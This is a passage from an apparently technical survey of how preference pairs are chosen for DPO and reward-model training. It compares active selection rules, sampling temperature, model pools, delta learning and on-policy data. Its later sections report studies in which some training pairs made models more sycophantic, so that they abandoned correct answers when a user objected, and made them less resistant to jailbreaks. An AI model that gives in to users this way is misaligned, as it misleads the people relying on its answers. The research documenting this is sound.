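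Double Thompson sampling is designed to find the best response. It draws a random reward for each candidate from its range and selects the candidate with the highest reward. It then repeats the draw until a different candidate has the highest reward, and pairs the two. A is highest in 81% of draws, B in 17%, C in 1% and D never, so the pair is A and B about 92% of the time.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* introduces a variant, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS). DRTS picks the first response in the same way, then makes a fresh draw and takes the candidate with the lowest reward. This second response is D seven times out of eight and C otherwise. The pair is A and D 71% of the time, B and D 15%, and A and C 10%. DRTS therefore mostly compares a good response with a bad one, but sometimes tries a candidate whose quality is unclear.

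DeltaUCB, also new in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, has the same aim but doesn't use randomness. It selects the pair with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB) on the probability that one response beats the other. A could beat C by as much as 3.3 + 1.0 = 4.3, and D by as much as 4.1. DeltaUCB selects A and C because C may turn out to be the worst of the four. If later labels narrowed C's range to between 0 and 2, it would switch to A and D.

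### A comparison with 30 models

Dwaracherla and colleagues adapted double Thompson sampling for training reward models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), and *ActiveUltraFeedback* takes most of its ensemble's settings from their work. Unlike most earlier studies, *ActiveUltraFeedback* tests each dataset on both a reward model and a language model trained with DPO.

The researchers had 30 open models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, respond to each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A selection rule picked two responses per prompt. In place of a human labeller, Qwen3-235B rated both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the one with the higher average became the chosen response. After every 64 prompts, the researchers updated the 20 heads on the labels collected so far.

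They then trained a DPO model and a reward model on each finished dataset, both starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. They tested the DPO model on school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, and the reward model on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model recognises better responses. The table shows gains in percentage points over the starting model, which scored 50.6 on average on the four benchmarks and 29.0 on RewardBench 2. The last two columns give the judge's average ratings.

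| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Best of four, and another of the four at random | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Infomax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
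| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

MaxMinLCB, another method for finding the best response, takes the candidate with the highest worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the rival against which that chance is lowest. In the small example, it would pair A with B.

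DRTS and DeltaUCB did about as well as having the judge rate all 30 responses, while using a fifteenth as much judging. Pairing responses by model size, as in the work on delta learning, gave the best DPO result without any labels. It also gave by far the worst reward model, probably because every comparison was between the same two models.

The advantage over random pairs in DPO looks solid. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS gained 11.4 points on average and DeltaUCB 10.1. These gains are slightly smaller than those in the table but still more than twice the gain from random pairs. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the advantage, with a gain of 25.9 points for DRTS and 7.7 for random pairs. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS gained 8.3 points on average and random pairs 3.6, so the advantage does not depend on a chat judge's scores. It also held with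 three other sets of prompts.

The evidence that active rules produce better reward models is weaker. Over the same five seeds, DRTS gained 27.7 points on RewardBench 2 and DeltaUCB gained 28.2, about the same as the 27.8 from a single run with random pairs. The researchers had tried up to 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the best-scoring ones, separately for DPO and for reward models, while random selection had no such settings to tune. With the other prompt sets, DeltaUCB beat random pairs by 2.3 to 3.9 points, and the researchers regard differences under 2 points on this benchmark as noise.

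It is also unclear how much the uncertainty estimates contribute. The 20 heads sat on a frozen Skywork reward model already trained on a large amount of preference data, so the selector benefited from many labels that the comparison doesn't count. A simple test would be to have the judge label the responses that this reward model scores highest and lowest, but none of the nine rules in the table does this. If it worked as well as DRTS, a developer with a good reward model could do without the ensemble.

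### Why finding the best responses did not help

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on duelling bandits, in which a system repeatedly chooses two options to compare. The system tries to minimise regret while learning, and regret depends on how far the chosen options fall short of the best one. A search engine that tests rankings on its users has this problem, because every bad ranking it tries gives users worse results. The system should therefore stop trying poor options as soon as it can.

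A developer building a dataset has no reason to avoid poor responses, because users never see them and they can serve as the rejected half of a pair. Both bandit methods achieved their aim, with chosen responses that had an average rating of 4.9, equal to the best of all 30. But their rejected responses averaged 4.6 and 4.7, so DPO was training the model to avoid answers nearly as good as the chosen ones. Labels on such close pairs are also less reliable, and similar pairs did badly in the 400-candidate runs described earlier.

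The two experiments varied different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the chosen response matters more than the rejected one. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the average response in the pool was already rated about 4.0 out of 5, which left little room to improve the chosen one. Across the rules other than Infomax, the average chosen rating ranged only from 4.5 to 4.9, while the average rejected rating ranged from 1.6 to 4.7. Pan and colleagues' closest pairs were the best and second-best of five responses, whereas double Thompson sampling tends to pick two of the best among 30.

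Infomax failed in a different way, by selecting mostly responses from small models. Large recent models got near-perfect ratings so consistently that the heads predicted them with little uncertainty, while small older models' ratings were erratic. As a result of this selection, Infomax's chosen responses were worse than those of any other rule. The reward model still gained about as much as with random pairs, but the DPO model had few good answers to learn from.

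The training method also matters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* repeats the comparison with SimPO and with IPO, another variant of DPO. These are the average gains on the same four benchmarks.

| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |

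Random pairs trained with SimPO did better than pairs chosen by any selection rule and trained with DPO. With SimPO, DRTS improved on random pairs by only 1.5 points, about the standard deviation between repeated runs. A developer who already has 60,000 labelled pairs might therefore gain more by changing the loss than by selecting pairs. Selection still saved labels, because models trained on DRTS and DeltaUCB pairs reached their best results with much less data. The researchers tuned the DPO settings only once, on the original UltraFeedback pairs, so other settings might have suited the random pairs better.

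### Fewer labels, more generation

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave a better model than the original UltraFeedback dataset or 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the best-of-four rule, while reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

Whether this saves money depends on the price of labels, as in the cost formula. On the UltraFeedback prompts, generating all 30 responses took about 600 GPU-hours, judging them all took another 600, and the selection loop took 32. The researchers judged every response in advance so that they could compare many rules. A developer using one rule would judge only two responses per prompt, which would take about 40 GPU-hours.

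At the same rate, 5,000 selected pairs would take about 55 GPU-hours and 10,000 would take about 110. Sixty thousand random pairs would take about 80, because the developer generates and judges only two responses per prompt. Selection therefore saves little or no computing time when an AI judge labels the pairs. With crowd workers at $1.30 a comparison, buying 10,000 labels instead of 60,000 saves $65,000, and the computing costs only $550 even at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour.

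Fewer labels also take less time to collect. At the pace of Skywork's annotators, 10,000 labels would take about a month and 60,000 about half a year. But the selection rule can't choose a batch without the results of the previous one. In batches of 64, collecting 10,000 labels takes 157 rounds, and the developer has to coordinate the models, the selector and the labellers in each one. Larger batches would make this easier, but the rule would choose more pairs using out-of-date estimates.

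The researchers also tested whether a smaller pool of models would do, using DRTS and DPO.

| Models in the pool | Average gain | Gain without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 15 largest | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 15 smallest | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 9.0 | 7.0 |

The pool of 10 lost ground only on AlpacaEval 2. It cuts the number of responses by two-thirds, but the cost of generating them falls by less because it keeps the five most expensive models. With only the 15 largest models, DRTS, which relies on wide quality gaps between responses, brought almost no benefit, presumably because even the worst response to most prompts was quite good.

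All of these results rely on simulated labels from Qwen3-235B, which were used both to update the selector and in training. Qwen3-235B is more consistent than a group of people would be. Human labellers might disagree more about close pairs from the same pool of models, which would probably favour wide gaps further. They might also care about things that the frozen reward model does not represent, which would make the selector worse at predicting which responses they will like.

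### Selecting among one model's responses

Responses from a single model differ much less than responses from 30 models, so the benefit of selection should be smaller. Feng and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in its second round of DPO. The model generated eight responses and ranked them by the reward implied by its probabilities. A Skywork reward model, standing in for a human, then compared the highest-ranked response with the lowest. The table compares this method with labelling two ordinary samples. The last column is the KL-penalised reward that DPO is meant to maximise, with β = 0.1.

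| Labelling schedule | Pair | Reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per round | Two samples | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Once per round | Highest and lowest of eight | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| Every training step | Two samples | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Every training step | Highest and lowest of eight | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |

For the same number of labels, selection improved the objective by about 0.3 in both cases. Most of the improvement came from staying closer to the reference model, and the reward itself was lower with labelling at every step. The policy's implied reward needs no extra training, but it is poor at detecting the policy's mistakes, because it gives a high rank to any response the policy has wrongly learned to favour. A separate scorer might have done better.

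Cercola and colleagues tested selection on a much smaller model, with 70 million parameters, and measured only the reward model's accuracy. Their method picks a promising response by Thompson sampling, then pairs it with another strong response, the response whose chance of winning is least certain, or a compromise between the two. With 1,400 labels from an AI judge, accuracy was between 57.7% and 59.7%, depending on how the second response was chosen, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 labels, always choosing another strong response did best, at 63.5% compared with 54.9% for random pairs.

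Those figures are too noisy to support a firm conclusion. The larger experiment was a single run, and random pairs gave a less accurate reward model with 3,500 labels than with 1,400. If the result holds up, comparing strong responses can help a reward model when all candidates come from the policy it will score. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that double Thompson sampling gave a worse reward model than random pairs, but it tested the reward model on a benchmark with a wide range of responses from other sources.

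### The case for near-ties

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that pairs with small reward differences are the most worth labelling, which sounds like the opposite of the advice from DRTS and DeltaUCB. They want to train a reward model that correctly orders every pair in a fixed collection, using as few labels as possible.

For this aim, the uncertainty about a pair's reward gap matters only if the gap could be on either side of zero. If the plausible range runs from 1 to 5, the order is settled, even though the range is wide. If it runs from −0.5 to 1, more labels are worth buying. Zhao and Jun's simpler method therefore labels the pair with the largest value of

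half-width of the range − |estimated gap|.

In the earlier four-candidate example, this method picks B and C, as Infomax does. The two differ on pairs with a wide range and a clear winner, which Infomax may still select.

Zhao and Jun illustrate the saving with d pairs that share no features, so labeling one pair provides no information about the others. One pair has a small reward gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a method that tries to reduce the uncertainty of every pair equally needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², while theirs needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

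Establishing the order of a pair from its own labels alone takes a number of labels proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)·Δ²), the inverse of the information in the last column of the first table. A pair with a gap of 0.1 needs about 80 times as many labels as one with a gap of 1. Near-ties therefore take up most of the labelling budget here, which is worthwhile only if the developer needs their order to be right.

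Zhao and Jun's tests show that labelling only the closest pairs can work poorly. In a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, choosing the pair with the smallest estimated gap did much worse than every other method, including random selection. The hard pairs all differed in similar ways, so labelling them gave little information about the rest. On the HH-RLHF dataset, Zhao and Jun's method predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than five alternatives. Its reward models also tended to pick better responses from a set of eight, though some of those differences were within the margin of error. Each prompt in the dataset had only two responses, so the method chose which prompts to label, not which responses.

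Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, also favour close contests. They borrow the format of a Swiss chess tournament, which pairs players with similar records in each round. Their version, Swiss InfoGain, uses the results so far to pair items so that p(1 − p) is as large as possible. They tested it on 100 simulated items and measured how well the estimated values correlated with the hidden true values.

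Random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat Swiss InfoGain, which used fewer than 2,500 on average, a reduction of about 86%. Elsewhere, the study reports only about 550 comparisons for Swiss InfoGain, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Selecting on p(1 − p) alone makes sense in this setting because each item has its own value and shares no features with the others, so ties are the most informative comparisons, as shown earlier.

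The simulation involved no language model, and few preference datasets resemble it. Even 550 comparisons among 100 items puts each item in 11 comparisons, while a typical developer buys one comparison per prompt. With so few labels, the developer can't rank the responses to any one prompt precisely and has to rely on features shared across prompts. A Swiss tournament could still help with a small set of important prompts, or with ranking whole models against each other.

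These results conflict less than the advice drawn from them. Close pairs help with getting fine distinctions right, while wide gaps help with improving a policy using DPO on a limited number of labels. A developer training a reward model probably needs some of both, since the model has to recognise bad answers as well as choose between good ones. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it, so their label savings may not fully carry over to the final policy.

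## Temperature, model pools and whose outputs to sample

A selection rule can only pick from the candidates a developer has generated. If these are all alike, the developer can get more variety by changing the decoding settings or sampling from other models, and either choice also affects what the policy learns.

### Temperature and top-p

A language model gives every possible next token a probability p. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales them to add up to one:

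p_T = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T).

With three possible tokens, this gives the following probabilities.

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Second | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, and discards the rest. At T = 1 and a top-p of 0.9, it keeps the first two tokens here, with probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, most of them unsuitable at any given point. Suppose the unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% at T = 1 and 0.3% at T = 1.5. A 500-token response has a 39% chance of containing at least one unsuitable token at T = 1 and a 78% chance at T = 1.5. Top-p removes most of this risk, so developers often combine it with a high temperature.

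Lowering the sampling temperature makes likely next tokens more likely, but it doesn't necessarily do the same for likely complete responses. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities of the possible next tokens and rescales them at every step, by an amount that depends on the text so far. This differs from squaring the probability of each complete response and rescaling once. Suppose a model refuses a request with one fixed sentence 40% of the time, and otherwise starts an answer that it can finish in ten equally likely ways. The refusal is the most probable single response, at 0.40 against 0.06 for each answer. Squaring whole-response probabilities would raise the refusal to 0.82 after rescaling. Per-token sampling at T = 0.5 lowers it to 0.31, because starting an answer is the more likely first step and the ten endings remain equally likely.

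A higher temperature usually widens the spread of rewards, σ, and lowers their mean. Under the normal model used earlier, the best of five candidates improves only if the mean falls by less than 1.16 times the rise in σ. With ten candidates, the multiplier is 1.54, so a larger sampling budget justifies a somewhat higher temperature.

Direct comparisons of temperatures for building preference pairs are hard to find. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the temperature at 1 and changed the selection rule instead. Their method, DivPO, chooses the most unusual of the responses that score near the top and rejects the most ordinary of those that score near the bottom. "Near" means within a set percentage of the range of scores. In the earlier example of ten scores from 1.0 to 8.0, a setting of 30% leaves four candidates for the chosen response (6.0,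 6.4, 7.0 and 8.0) and two for the rejected one (1.0 and 2.8). One measure of unusualness is low probability under the model.

"Diverse Preference Optimization" tested its method, DivPO, by asking an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for five keywords for a story, with 100 candidates for each of 5,000 titles. At the 30% setting, DivPO's keywords were 74.6% more diverse than those from DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and their average reward was 6.4% lower. They were also 13.6% more diverse than the original model's, with a 39.6% higher reward. Raising the original model's temperature gave less diversity than DivPO at the same quality. In another task, which asked for random personal profiles, a higher temperature sharply reduced quality.

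The same reward model selected the training pairs and scored the results, so the quality figures may be inflated. The tasks were also creative ones, where an unusual answer is often welcome. On a factual question, an unusual answer that scores well may be an error the reward model missed.

### Pools of models

Sampling from several models adds variety without setting any of them to a high temperature. UltraFeedback's developers sampled four of 17 models for each prompt (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *More is Less*). A developer with fewer models can also vary the system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's text. The developer might ask for a brief answer in one version and a careful explanation of what is uncertain in another.

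Sampling from a pool of models widens the range of quality because the pool's variance is the variance within each model plus the variance between the models' averages. If the two are equal, σ rises by a factor of 1.41. The best of five responses from the pool is then as good, on average, as the best of about 12 from a single model of average quality.

A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback beat open alternatives by over 6.3% in accuracy on human preferences. *UltraFeedback* (2023) attributes this to the quality and diversity of the data. The alternatives' training data differed in many other ways, so it is hard to know how much the model pool contributed.

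A pool of stronger models doesn't necessarily produce better preference data. When the *Olmo 3* developers updated their earlier preference data with responses from stronger models, the trained model did not improve. They got significant gains only after designing the judged pairs so that the two responses differed greatly in quality. The pool tests in *ActiveUltraFeedback* similarly found little benefit when the pool had no weak models.

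### Learning the source instead of the quality

If most of the chosen responses come from one model, the policy can lower the DPO loss by imitating that model's habits. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a single habit reveals when one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Suppose the habit, such as using headings, appears in a share p_c of the chosen responses and p_r of the rejected ones. Someone who looks only for headings, and guesses when both responses or neither have them, identifies the chosen response with accuracy

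1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2.

If the two shares are 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%, without knowing which answer is better. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy. In a varied pool, the model that uses headings more often sometimes writes the rejected response, so headings become less informative. But a varied pool doesn't stop habits that correlate with quality from predicting the label. If better models tend to write longer answers, for example, length will still predict it.

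An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. One model might use more headings in mathematics and the other more in programming, so that headings do not distinguish the models overall. The policy can still learn a different shortcut for each subject, because it can tell mathematics questions from programming ones.

Wang and colleagues tested how the source of the responses affects safety. They used DPO to train six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on different sets of response pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, then measured how often attacks made the models answer harmful requests. The table gives averages over the six models. The results in the middle column were judged by GPT-4o. In the last column, any response without a standard refusal phrase counts as a successful attack.

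| Chosen and rejected responses | Success rate, by judge | Success rate, by refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from the dataset, over the model's own | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-4o's response, over the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| Larger model's response, over the model's own | 55% | 85% |
| Best and worst from six similar-sized models | 28% | 63% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, including GPT-4o | 22% | 36% |
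| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| Best and worst of the model's own | 14% | 54% |

The source of the responses only partly explains the poor results in the top three rows. Nobody checked which of the two responses was safer in those datasets, while a reward model or human did in the others. The rows that used a reward model to pick the best and worst responses give a fairer comparison. The models' own responses did better than either pool when GPT-4o judged the results, but the pool of 11 did best when the measure was refusal phrases. GPT-4o's judgment is probably the more reliable measure. One Mistral model trained on the six-model pool rarely used a refusal phrase, which gave it a success rate of 89% on that measure, but GPT-4o found only 3% of its responses fully harmful.

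The policy seems to have learned to recognise the source of the responses. When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues then tried removing obvious clues from pairs in which a human-preferred response was paired with the model's own. The success rate, originally 51%, was 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they cleaned up formatting and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt. Either the policy was using subtler clues or the unchecked labels caused much of the poor result.

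The source of the pairs made little difference to scores on five general benchmarks. Most of these are multiple-choice tests, which a short DPO run may barely affect, so they are a poor measure of the quality of written answers.

### Delta learning

Some developers sample from just two models and skip the labelling, as in the Olmo 3 pairs, where model size determines which response is preferred. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues that this can improve a policy even when neither model is better than the policy, because DPO learns from the difference between the two responses.

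In a small formatting experiment, DPO moved a model's outputs in the direction of the difference between preferred and rejected answers, far past anything in the data. The model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it averaged 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

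The main experiment began with the supervised 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 and tested it on 11 benchmarks. The middle column gives the chosen model's own average score.

| Preference data | Chosen model's score | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
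| Original Tülu 3 data, labelled by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The best pairs from small models did as well as the original data, whose GPT-4o labels cost roughly $10,000. Generating the responses took about 6% as much computation. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the best pairs, and relabelling those pairs with GPT-4o gave a similar score of 62.9.

The researchers also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the average quality gap between the paired models' responses widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Making the chosen responses better than the policy's own brought little further benefit, but taking the chosen responses from a much weaker model reduced the gain.

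They explain why this can work using a simple classifier whose accuracy depends on the direction of its weights. Training moves the policy's weights towards the stronger teacher's and away from the weaker one's. The stronger teacher's weights are closer to the ideal direction, so the difference between the two teachers' weights points partly that way, even if both teachers are poor. The teachers' errors also push the policy in other directions, but with many weights these pushes are nearly unrelated to the policy's own errors. For an 80% accurate policy with teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of random teacher pairs improve the policy when there are more than 2,000 weights. Real language models aren't random, so their errors may overlap more with the policy's.

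*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found a similar effect with long reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning from a 7-billion-parameter model made the policy worse, while fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved it. Yet DPO on pairs with the 7-billion-parameter model's response as preferred and a 3-billion-parameter model's as rejected improved the policy as much as DPO on DeepSeek-R1 responses checked for correctness.

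Delta learning has spread to published recipes. The *Olmo 3* developers combined pairs based on model size with pairs based on a judge's ratings because the two improved different skills. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the making of SmolLM3, a small open model. BestHub's summary, *Smol Training Playbook*, reports that the developers also used size-based pairs, with responses from Qwen3-32B as preferred and those from Qwen3-0.6B as rejected. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that preference training added 15 to 20 percentage points on instruction-following tests, though that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the pairing.

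### Where a fixed pair of models fails

A quality gap between chosen and rejected responses doesn't guarantee an improvement. Training the Tülu model to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5's 72-billion-parameter model over those from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made Tülu worse. In both cases the rejected responses were probably much better than Tülu's own, so DPO was training it to avoid good responses.

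Model size can also be a poor guide to which response is right. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked labels that favor the larger model's response against known answers. In most pairs both responses were wrong, and checking the final answers distinguished only 18% to 24% of pairs. Among those, the larger model was right in 85% to 89% of pairs on search tasks but only about 66% on reasoning tasks. Training on pairs from one family's search models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, did not improve a stronger policy.

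Curci and colleagues found that models gained less from preference data when the responses came from a fixed pair of models. The original preference data for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, built using many models and a judge, raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. When they replaced the responses with ones from a fixed pair, training lowered the score by 0.1 points on average across several pairings from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained less from a fixed pair than from the original data. Adding more generating models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most models, so variety itself helped.

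These results are hard to reconcile with *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where pairs from two small Qwen models raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from 50.0 to 55.0, while its original data raised it to 54.8. The larger OLMo improved on the same kinds of test, including mathematics and instruction following. The two studies used different pairs and policies of different sizes, and either difference could matter. A fixed pair also did very well for DPO in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. A developer should probably try a few thousand such pairs on the actual policy before relying on them.

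Even when average scores improve, the policy may pick up unwanted traits. The best small-model pairs reduced Tülu's average score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7. The researchers suggest this happened because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama pairs also lowered the score, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama model was more resistant than the smaller one. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the shared prompts may be partly responsible.

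*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces another trait to the choice of models. The researchers asked factual questions that the models answered correctly, then objected to the answers and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it. Qwen3-32B, which supplied the chosen responses in the size-based pairs, switched 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which supplied the rejected ones.

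Training only on those pairs gave a rate of 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%, well below the starting rate. Across 15 policies trained on different pairs of models, the log-ratio of the two models' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained policy's rate. This fits the earlier formula, in which the reward that DPO learns is the log-ratio of the chosen and rejected distributions.

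A person checking the data would not have noticed this. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the researchers found none in which a model gave in to a mistaken user. Removing up to 60,000 automatically flagged examples had little effect. Training on only the judged pairs, which came from a varied pool, produced less than half the increase. Developers using a fixed pair should therefore test both models for unwanted traits, and be wary if the chosen model shows more of them.

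### Coverage

The other obvious source of candidates is the policy itself. Its responses contain the mistakes it actually makes, but they may rarely include the answers it should learn. Coverage is a way to measure this problem. For a target policy π, which the developer hopes to reach, and a sampling distribution μ, it is

C = max over y of π(y|x) / μ(y|x).

A lower value is better, and C is 1 only if the distributions are identical.

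In the earlier example about the South African president, the answer that advised checking had a probability of 5% under the reference model and 89% under the ideal policy at β = 0.5. The ratio of the ideal policy's probability to the reference model's is 17.8 for that answer and 0.12 for the others combined, so C is about 18. If half the samples came from another model that advised checking 55% of the time, that answer would make up 30% of all samples and C would fall to about 3.

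If a reward model's mean squared error on the sampled responses is ε², its mean squared error on the target policy's responses is at most C·ε², because no response is more than C times as likely under the target policy as under the sampling distribution. With ε² = 0.1, this limit is 1.8 when the responses are sampled from the reference model and 0.3 when they are sampled from the mixture.

DPO's loss also doesn't depend on how the policy divides probability between the responses in the data and those missing from it. Suppose the reference model gives responses a, b and c probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the data only compares a with b. A policy with probabilities of 0.8, 0.08 and 0.12 has the same loss as one with 0.3, 0.03 and 0.67, because a is ten times as likely as b in both. If c is nonsense, the second policy produces nonsense 67% of the time. Sampling from the policy during training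 would reveal this. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) argues for such sampling in terms of coverage.

For complete texts, however, C is usually enormous. It is at least e^KL, because the largest log-ratio can't be smaller than the average. One of the DPO runs by Feng and colleagues ended with a KL divergence of 35, so C was at least 10^15. No dataset could cover every wording at that distance. Training still works because what a model learns from one response carries over to similar ones, so a developer needs to cover the kinds of response that matter, as in the two groups above.

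### The policy's own responses or another model's

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) made an early general case for on-policy data, meaning responses that the current policy generates. It argues that on-policy sampling and losses that push down bad responses both concentrate probability on the best responses, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match everything in its data. DPO does this to some extent even with off-policy data, because it pushes down the rejected responses.

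*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that work with images, makes the stronger theoretical claim that DPO can't learn a response the reference model would never produce, because the implied reward becomes infinite and the gradient vanishes. This is true of a response with a probability of exactly zero, but language models give almost every text some probability, and a pair with a very unlikely response starts training with the same weight as any other.

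Experiments don't consistently favour either the trained model's own responses or those of other models. In safety tests by Wang and colleagues, the models' own responses did best by the judge's measure. But *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which they had no clear advantage. DPO training raised the model's average score from 63.9 to 64.3 when its own responses were chosen over a smaller Llama's, and to 64.5 when both responses came from other, weaker models. The two runs also used different prompts, and the gap is too small to favour either source.

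*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) suggests that policies need different kinds of candidates at different stages of training. It notes that some developers start with on-policy data, while others train on other models' responses first. Starting with other models' responses makes sense if the policy seldom produces a good answer. Once it often produces good answers, its own responses are better for finding its remaining mistakes.

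### Fresh candidates for each round

On-policy responses go out of date as training changes the policy. Suppose the ideal policy in the president example now advises users to check 89% of the time. The old candidates would mostly show mistakes the policy has stopped making, and would contain no examples of a new mistake, such as needlessly advising users to check the capital of France.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) explains why sampling new responses each round can help. If a round has enough comparisons, the updated policy is close to the target. Its responses then cover the target better than the previous policy's did, so the next round's comparisons produce a smaller error. Because this depends on each round being large enough, a developer with 10,000 labels shouldn't divide them into so many rounds that each one gives only a rough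 estimate of how to update the policy.

Pan and colleagues point out that frequent rounds also require a judge or human labellers to be available throughout training. As a compromise, they describe generating one batch from the policy before starting or resuming DPO, and mixing it with existing data from other models.

Fresh candidates may also be less varied. In Lanchantin and colleagues' personal profiles task, 24.1% of the names, cities and occupations from the original model were distinct, compared with 20.4% after DPO on a fixed dataset and 8.5% after DPO with new samples at every step. DivPO with new samples raised the share to 54.1%. The task had only one prompt, which probably exaggerated the changes. Still, if the rewards for a policy's responses are less spread out, every later round is less productive. Developers can check the spread by scoring a few responses to a sample of prompts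 before setting n for the new round.

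## Samplers tilted by a reward

Developers usually sample candidates from an unmodified model and then use a scorer to favour the good ones. They can also tilt the sampling itself, so that high-reward responses come up more or less often than the model would normally produce them. An obvious target is π_opt, the policy that DPO is meant to reach, which reweights the reference model by exp(r/β). Its responses would resemble those of the finished model. Sampling from it exactly would require the true reward, but a reward model allows an approximation.

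### Statistical rejection sampling

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, adapt a standard statistical method. They draw a response from the supervised model, which serves as the reference model, and accept it with probability

exp( (r − r_max) / β ),

where r is its reward and r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. The reference model produces response y with probability π_ref(y), so the chance of drawing it and then accepting it is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r/β). This is π_opt up to a constant, and there is no need to calculate the sum Z(x). Subtracting r_max just keeps the acceptance probability from exceeding one.

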